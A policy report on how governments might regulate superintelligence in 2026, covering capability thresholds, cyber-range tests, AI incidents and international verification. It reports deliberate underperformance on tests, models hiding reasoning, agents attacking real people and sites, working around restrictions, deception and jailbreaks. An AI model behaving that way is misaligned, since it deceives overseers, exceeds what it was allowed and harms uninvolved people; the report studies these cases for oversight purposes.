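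A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and its good behaviour is then weak evidence that it would not misuse an ability elsewhere. Awareness affects tests of whether it has the ability only if it fails on purpose, which can happen. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored too well. It then did much worse at multiplication than it had when high scores carried no penalty. A legal threshold would create a similar incentive for any model disposed to avoid restrictions.

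Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is failing a test on purpose, but this method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and training as log-perplexity falls, and current methods of auditing alignment to deteriorate further. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Evaluators can also train the model briefly on the test task, which often brings out a hidden skill. However, this requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have.

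Even evaluators with good access may be unable to show their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations anyway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on the share of AI research that AI performs, human oversight of agents and the use of compute. These would give regulators warning of a self-improving laboratory, but a rival company or a foreign government would have to trust whoever took the measurements.

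### Which rules the failures weaken

Each of these problems also affects rules outside a separate regime for superintelligence. The AI Act and SB 53 rely on training compute, so better algorithms weaken them too. Amodei's waiting period and the court order that the nonprofits want both require someone to decide when one model is more capable than another. Rules based on use are less affected, since an agency can tell that a program ranks job applicants without knowing how intelligent it is.

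The threshold for a separate regime is harder to set than the lower steps of a graduated law. Regulators can choose those steps by examining models that already exist, and correct them after seeing what the next models do. Nobody can measure the log-perplexity or capability score of a superintelligence yet, so its threshold has to be extrapolated, and Pachocki, who has access to OpenAI's best models, says he does not know what will appear at 0.68. If developers below the threshold have no duty to report anything, a regulator may not discover that it set the threshold too high until a dangerous model exists. Requiring reports from the lower tier would reduce that risk, but would make the two-tier approach more like a graduated one.

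Regulators can combine imperfect measures by covering any model that meets any one of several thresholds. Among the OpenAI models that Kaplan compared, a rule covering any model with a capability score above 140 or a log-perplexity below 0.88 would have included o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 but not GPT-4o. Such a rule would produce more false alarms than a single threshold, which is acceptable when an alarm only leads to a few weeks of inspection, but much less so when it leads to a ban. Thresholds are therefore good enough for deciding whom a regulator should examine, but weak grounds for forbidding a system without examining it. This weakens the case for prohibition most, because a ban would either cover many harmless projects or have a real chance of missing the dangerous one.

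A legislature could also write a compute threshold that falls automatically. If efficiency triples every year, dividing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by three each year would keep it at the same level of capability. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100 chips could perform in seven weeks. Those chips would be worth roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. The measurement would still be sound, but small developers would by then face the strict rules.

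## Do present systems already pose the dangers assigned to the upper tier?

The two-tier approach needs a real difference in danger between systems above and below the threshold, wherever regulators put it. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders thought the difference was large, and compared the risks of existing AI to those of other internet technologies. By the end of 2026 there was evidence on the three dangers that supporters of special rules mostly fear: AI that can do enormous damage, AI that people cannot restrain, and AI that builds its own successors.

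Comparing present AI systems to internet technologies offers limited reassurance, because those technologies have already enabled catastrophic damage. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. California's SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion as a catastrophe. But NotPetya took skilled hackers to create, from Russia's military according to Western governments, and it could do only what they had programmed. A model that could break into a network on its own would give similar power to people without those skills.

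### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the best public evidence on whether models can do this. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

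Results on two earlier cyber ranges give some idea of the pace of progress. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Human professionals take about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the later results for both.

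| Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

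A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault. Twelve successes in twelve runs could still be partly luck, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would complete all twelve about one time in twenty. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At the lower price, somebody could attack a thousand similar networks for $168,000. Both models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and had expected it to last much longer.

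Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they started with roughly the access of an intruder who had already broken in. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated defences but no security team monitoring it.

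The missing security team may be the most important of these limits. In September the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra. The model succeeded in all of the network attack simulations but scored 52% on evasion tasks, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". An alert security team might therefore have caught the intruder in Zero Energy, where nobody was looking for one. But the institute calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do better with other tools or prompts.

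Safeguards also reduce the danger, though they do not make the public version safe. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from GPT-6 Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰), compared with more than 99% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. One answer is also far from a complete attack. However, someone who stole the model's weights could avoid the account checks.

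Attackers outside the laboratory seem to be using AI more. In April, two British ministers warned businesses in an open letter that models were becoming able to do work that had once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and Burnham did not say which models the attackers had used.

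OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy, and the institute says its results support that rating. The 2023 comparison therefore no longer fits the leading models, though it still fits most AI, since none of this evidence concerns software that ranks job applicants or recommends films. Even for the leading models, the test showed a serious danger of a familiar kind, which falls short of the worldwide and permanent failure that OpenAI cited to justify an international authority.

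### Unintended actions and a shelved model

A powerful tool for criminals would not by itself be a loss of control, but some models have also attacked targets that nobody gave them. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. The institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later, says staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

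*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which the institute published in October, gave more detail. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it frequently said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse in a setting that seemed real.

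The institute had chosen permissive conditions, with an open internet connection and some safety filters off. Anthropic's own disclosure that month, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also covered ordinary work inside the company. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

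ABC News reports in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that some observers called the attack a "warning shot". Pachocki's September essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) adds that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking other limits that their training should have taught them to respect. Pachocki thinks such training can work well on average and still fail in situations it did not cover.

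In all these cases people failed to restrain an AI system but could still shut it down. A full loss of control would look more like a scenario from Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, as described in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The incidents that the institute and Anthropic disclosed did not go nearly that far. However, an hour's response time helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. Noticing may become harder, partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to spot problems. Pachocki explains that models now mix this reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and can do more without writing anything down.

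OpenAI has changed its plans in response to such problems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company paused some of the training of its latest models after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that it paused training of its most capable models in September. Late that month it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

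These decisions to delay products concerned whether a model would obey, which is the central worry about superintelligence. OpenAI also requires a model to pass an alignment check before its staff may use it. Earlier proposals reserved controls on internal use for the most dangerous systems, but OpenAI now applies them to models it sells to the public a few weeks later. No law made OpenAI adopt the check, and the company could drop it if a rival pulled ahead.

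### AI that speeds up AI research

Based on internal results, Pachocki expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. Alongside his essay, OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each day of human work in mid-August. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, and those in the top tenth spent more than $7,000. OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028.

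The 3.1 figure is OpenAI's measure of effort, though Kahn describes it as research output. Three days of an agent's work may produce less than one good day of a person's, or a result that nobody needed. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and researchers gave agents very little high-level planning to do.

A standard formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows why the remaining human work matters so much. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research *k* times faster than people, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then becomes

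1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. With *k* = 20, automating half the work makes research only 1.9 times faster. Automating 90% makes it 6.9 times faster, and automating everything makes it 20 times faster. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help would therefore fit a laboratory in which people still did about half the work, and most of the acceleration would come with the last tenth. The formula leaves out computing power, which would hold back even a fully automated laboratory, because experiments need chips however quickly somebody designs them.

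If progress follows roughly this pattern, a government watching from outside would see modest gains for a long time and then very large ones. The AI Security Institute (2026) gave a similar warning in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November. Its leaders wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", according to Self (2026) in *Burnham*. They said that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them. They called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

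The letter deserves more weight than a company's essay because the institute has no model to sell and sees the work of several laboratories. But the letter is still a judgement about where AI is heading. The institute did not say that any company had achieved recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to achieve it safely.

### Slower forecasts

Other well-informed people expect a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel, a podcaster who had long been among the more cautious forecasters, would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In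 *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. Someone who sides with Erdil can reply that a computer can check a proof, while most jobs offer no such test, and Narayanan and Kapoor would add that organizations adopt even good tools slowly. Pachocki himself says that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. AI research falls in between, since a laboratory can measure whether a new model predicts text better but cannot so easily measure whether a research question was the right one to ask.

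If Erdil's median is right, legislators would have time to learn from many generations of models before writing rules for the last one. Strict rules adopted in 2027 might then burden developers for more than a decade and end up applying to a technology that had changed completely. But a one-in-five chance of a much earlier explosion is large for a danger of this kind, and such an explosion would leave little more than two years to prepare. Even the slower forecast therefore supports preparing emergency powers and inspectors now, though it is a weaker reason to use those powers.

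### How ordinary regulation copes when AI fails

The two-tier approach also assumes that ordinary regulation can deal with current AI, and two cases from 2026 give conflicting evidence on this. In the first, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

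California did close to what a regulator should do. It acted before anyone was hurt, restricted the kind of driving that had gone wrong, and left alone a service that seems to make roads safer.

In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam and seems not to have led to an investigation. But it took two months for anyone to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

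A bogus tip is far less serious than a car ignoring a police roadblock, so the two delays don't fairly compare the two regulators, but the reasons for the difference are useful. A driverless car breaks the rules in front of witnesses, and its operator needs the state's permission to put it on the road. Claude acted through a web form, where the police could not distinguish it from a person sending a false tip. No agency had licensed it to use the internet, so none could withdraw permission. SB 53's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would probably not have applied to an ignored tip.

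The gap in reporting extends beyond one case. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Ball told Axios in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, though it was working on one. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The laboratory whose agent carried out such an attack might still have no deadline for reporting it.

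An ordinary law could close most of this gap by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do online and to report unauthorized actions quickly. It would have to cover small models too. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from Anthropic's smallest line of models, so a regime for superintelligence would not have covered it, and a rule limited to each year's best models might not have either.

### Crossed, approaching, or no single line

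Some people conclude that present AI systems already pose upper-tier dangers. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for regulating the most powerful models used to depend on hypothetical abilities, but that the time when they need their own rules "has now arrived". The Zero Energy results support this for cyberattacks. If it is also true of the other dangers, OpenAI's original exemption for existing systems must be dropped, and the upper tier must include models already on sale. OpenAI has partly accepted this by asking Congress for mandatory rules on frontier laboratories. Prohibitionists would have a harder problem, because a ban on superintelligence would leave the dangerous models in use. The nonprofits' proposed court order would not withdraw them either.

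A freeze at this level would also carry a risk. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models is that defenders need them against other people's AI, and he thinks there is only a short time to secure critical systems. Kahn calls this circular, since it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki's argument is a better case for using existing models to repair software, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, than for building the next model at full speed.

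The British government believes AI is approaching the upper tier. Burnham spoke of a coming "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, and proposed international guardrails before then. This view fits the evidence on AI research, where people still choose the questions and rescue many of the longer tasks. It also provides the best argument for the two-tier approach, because governments would still have time to build a separate regime before they needed it. Supporters of a ban can use the same evidence to argue that this is the last safe moment to stop. The evidence is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position as long as full automation remains far off. Under either a licensing regime or a ban, regulators would need warning from inside the laboratories, so they would have to start inspecting systems that nobody calls superintelligent.

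The evidence best fits the view that these dangers do not all begin at a single level of capability. Models became very good at breaking into networks while they were still mediocre at avoiding detection and poor at planning research. A small model ignored its limits in Philadelphia, and much larger ones did so elsewhere. Pachocki argues that AI does not have to exceed every human ability to become very dangerous: "it just needs to surpass enough of them." Superintelligence, which requires superiority in nearly every field, could therefore arrive well after several of the dangers that people associate with it.

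A system may pose one of these dangers without the others, which favours a graduated regime with a separate trigger for each. A model that can break into well-defended networks would need tighter security and access limited to vetted users, even if it could not do research. A laboratory that let AI direct its research would need inspectors, even if its models did poorly on hacking tests. Critics of dividing AI regulation into tiers would welcome rules that also covered small models, but they would want equal attention to harms that build up slowly.

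A two-tier scheme could survive in a narrower form, with an upper tier that begins with AI that builds its successors without human direction rather than with a level of overall intelligence. This is the danger most likely to be irreversible. Prohibitionists could aim their ban at the same activity, and Amodei would then be an unexpected ally, because he also opposes full recursive self-improvement.

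## Must rules for the most advanced systems be international, and can they be made to bind?

If the dangers of advanced AI appear one at a time, a country can write a rule for each on its own. Such a rule might fail if a foreign system does harm across the border, developers move their work to a laxer country, or rivals abroad continue the same work.

Harm from AI systems already crosses borders. *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) mentions an Australian government portal among the sites that OpenAI's agents hacked. Australia can pursue a foreign company after a break-in, but its regulators had no say beforehand in how OpenAI ran its agents.

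A laboratory is harder to move than a bank account because it needs staff, electricity and many chips, but a developer can rent chips in another country without moving anyone. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A company avoiding a strict training law could also rent computing power abroad. Its government could regulate the company wherever its computers are, and other governments could bar it from selling in their markets, as the European Union can. National law can therefore deal with much of the relocation problem.

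A national law cannot deal with a rival that operates entirely abroad and doesn't need that country's market. Because many of the leading developers are American, an American law would cover much of the frontier, but MIRI estimates that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months. If that is right, the essential agreement is between two countries. The other 190 or so could join later, although some would have to help track chips.

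### Two states deciding whether to race

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows why that agreement is difficult. Suppose two states lead in AI and each must either pace its development or race. If both pace, each gets 6 units of benefit. A state that races alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 2. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 6 again. But any racing, by one side or both, carries a chance *p* that both lose everything. The expected benefits to a state are then:

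| Its choice | If the other side paces | If the other side races |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pace | 6 | 2(1 − *p*) |
| Race | 10(1 − *p*) | 6(1 − *p*) |

If the other side races, racing is always the better reply, because 6(1 − *p*) is three times 2(1 − *p*). If the other side paces, racing is better when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 6, that is, when *p* is below 0.4. Below 0.4, each state therefore gains by racing whatever the other does. With *p* at 0.1, both race and each expects 5.4, which is less than the 6 each would get if both paced, so they have accepted a one-in-ten chance of losing everything for no gain. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides acting sensibly on their own both end up worse off.

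Above 0.4, a lone racer expects less than 6, and each side prefers to pace if it is sure the other will. It has to be fairly sure, though. If *q* is the probability that the other side paces, pacing is the better choice when

6*q* + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) > 10(1 − *p*)*q* + 6(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

which simplifies to *q* > 2(1 − *p*) / (3*p*). With *p* at 0.5, a state must be more than 67% confident in its rival. Two governments that were both terrified of superintelligence could still race because neither believed the other would stop.

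Above 0.4, an agreement therefore needs only enough inspection to reassure each state that the other is pacing, and penalties are unnecessary. Below 0.4, a state would cheat even if it fully trusted its partner, so the agreement must make cheating unprofitable.

That does not necessarily require a world court. If the honest side discovers the cheating in time, it can start racing too. This reduces the cheat's expected benefit from 10(1 − *p*) to 6(1 − *p*), which is less than the 6 it had before cheating. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a side that is already racing. If *d* is the probability of discovery in time, cheating leaves a side worse off when (1 − *p*)(10 − 4*d*) is less than 6.

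| Chance of total loss, *p* | What keeps both sides pacing |
|---:|---|
| 10% | At least an 83% chance of discovering cheating in time |
| 20% | At least a 63% chance |
| 30% | At least a 36% chance |
| 50% | Each side at least 67% confident that the other will pace |
| 60% | At least 44% confident |
| 80% | At least 17% confident |

The percentages depend on invented benefits, but in general, whatever the benefits, the less the two states fear a disaster, the better their inspectors have to be.

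The example assumes that both sides agree about *p*, but real governments may not. If one thinks *p* is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.5, the first will race unless inspection is very good, and the second, knowing this, will race as well. The less worried government in effect decides for both. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore be very useful even without rules.

The two sides are also equal in the example. Suppose instead that the stronger state expects 8 from a race and the weaker one only 4. If *p* is below 0.25, the stronger state then does better when both race than when both pace. Even perfect inspection would not persuade it to pace, so the weaker state would have to offer it something else.

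The example also treats pacing as perfectly safe and two racers as no more dangerous than one. It leaves out the companies, which may want to race when their government does not, and the rest of the world, which would lose everything along with the racers without having made any choice.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

OpenAI's leaders took the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model in 2023. The agency was founded in 1957, and most of its inspections now rest on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can pick up traces of undeclared enrichment. They try to detect promptly whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing, an amount the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Many countries have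 also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit other sites at short notice.

The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot force its way into a building, shut down a reactor or fine anyone. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, announced the next year that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. OpenAI's leaders wanted an authority that could restrict how companies deployed their models, which would have to be considerably stronger than the agency they named.

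A worse problem with the nuclear precedent is that the treaty lets five states, including the United States and China, keep their weapons. Both voluntarily admit inspectors to some civilian sites, but neither has ever opened its whole nuclear programme to an international agency. An AI agreement would have to begin with these two countries. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, two rivals that distrusted each other agreed to inspections with no international agency in charge, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for years.

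AI also lacks a good equivalent of plutonium, and model weights are the worst candidate. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and anyone with an ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy it in a little over two hours. The copy emits no radiation. Because copying leaves the original in place, an inspector who counted the files would find nothing missing.

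Advanced chips are more promising because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. Large collections are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling, whereas 100 chips need about as much power as a supermarket. But chips have many innocent uses, and people can use them from another continent. The number that matters also keeps changing, because better algorithms reduce how many chips a dangerous model needs every year. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the agency's figure of 8 kilograms has remained useful.

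The analogy therefore works reasonably well while a model is being made, but poorly afterwards. Inspectors would have to do most of their work before and during training, and developers would have to guard the finished weights, because nobody can recall them after a theft.

The nuclear system also grew slowly. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work came into force in 1970.

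### Checking what happens inside a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2025, is probably the most detailed study of verification for AI. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The separate devices matter because a government that distrusts its rival will also distrust its rival's chips, but a simple device that both sides have taken apart is easier to trust.

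The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit explained in 2023 how inspectors could check a training run without watching all of it. The developer records its code, data and regular copies of the unfinished weights, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record so that the developer cannot alter it later without being detected. The inspectors then repeat the calculations for randomly chosen segments. If the results match the record, the developer probably trained the model as it said.

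Inspectors need to repeat only a few segments. If a fraction *f* of the record is false and they repeat *n* random segments, their chance of missing every false one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5% of the record false and 60 segments repeated, that chance is 4.6%. If the developer divided the run into 10,000 segments, the inspectors would repeat only 0.6% of the work. To protect trade secrets, they could do this on a sealed machine inside the developer's building that reveals only whether the results match.

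None of this helps with a data centre that nobody has declared. Finding one takes chip records, electricity data, satellites, spies and informants. Without such checks, a country can sign a treaty and secretly break it. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history.

Several mediocre methods of detecting cheating can work well together if they fail for different reasons. In the two-state example with *p* at 10%, an agreement needed an 83% chance of discovering cheating. Three independent methods, each with a 45% chance of detecting it, would just reach that level (1 − 0.55³). But a secret site with smuggled chips would evade both the built-in features and the attached devices, so detection would depend entirely on the methods that rely on people.

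Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Little public evidence from 2026 suggests that governments have caught up. Companies also limit what they disclose. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment even though it had invited the evaluators, and an American company would presumably show Chinese inspectors less.

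Large training runs are the easiest thing for inspectors to detect. It is much harder to verify whether AI is building its own successors, because the same chips can run an agent that answers customers and an agent that designs experiments, and the two may look alike from outside. An agreement on recursive self-improvement would need either inspectors with access to a laboratory's internal records or an indirect rule, such as a cap on the computing power the laboratory may use for research.

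### Trade sanctions and sabotage

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a scheme that would need far fewer international inspectors. An international organization would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check that its regulation met a common standard. Member countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

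Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments, and airlines from a country that fails one cannot start new routes to the United States. This gives the country a commercial reason to improve its supervision, without foreign inspectors having to examine every aircraft.

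In the two-state example, certification would reduce the benefit of racing because a state that raced would lose trade. That threat works best against small and medium-sized economies, so it is a good way to deal with developers who relocate there. It is much weaker against the United States or China, because a country that cut off either would hurt itself badly. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could do its most dangerous work in a defence laboratory without losing its certificate.

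Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. If a state saw a rival about to gain complete dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project, perhaps first with a cyberattack on the training run and, in the extreme case, by bombing the data centre. Knowing this, neither state would try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To make it more stable, they want states to tell each other what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

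Sabotage deters racing only if it harms the racer beyond stopping its project. Suppose *p* is 10% and sabotage works half the time. If a state returned to pacing after its project failed, it would expect 7.5 from racing (half of 6 plus half of 9), compared with 6 from pacing. The attack would have to destroy at least another 3 units, half the value of pacing, to make racing no longer worthwhile. Hacking one training run might not do that much damage, and bombing a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars might start a war.

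A state would also have to guess when a foreign training run was about to become intolerable, and given the problems with measuring capability, it could easily be wrong. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody can see. Each side would also have a reason to hide its best work underground, which would make verification harder. Deterrence may be what remains if diplomacy fails, but it requires much of the same information about foreign laboratories that a treaty would.

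### What governments and companies have agreed

Several initiatives now exist or are on the way. None creates a separate regime for superintelligence.

| Initiative | What it covers | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Frontier models | None | Company staff, outside auditors, boards |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | AI of any kind | No treaty | Nobody |
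| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Military use of AI of any kind | No treaty | Nobody |
| Britain's Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Mainly frontier and self-improving AI | Undecided | Independent experts |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Non-military AI of any kind | None | Nobody |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about frontier models despite its title, which follows the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the people who signed it with Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

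1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

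Banks organize their risk management similarly, and a company that did all this properly would be safer. But the signatories did not promise to tell the government what the auditors find, and they set no level of danger at which a company must stop. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows that laws might eventually follow.

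The accord does almost nothing about the race between states, since only American companies signed it. It also does little about the race among those companies, because a company could install all four layers and still develop its next model as fast as it liked.

The agreement with China came a few days earlier, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the two countries set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints this statement together with the White House's, which announced the same agreement but used the term "SI incidents". Despite the American wording, the channel covers all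 AI, not only superintelligence.

Neither statement defines an incident or obliges anyone to report one. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Before the US-China summit, officials had at least discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important.

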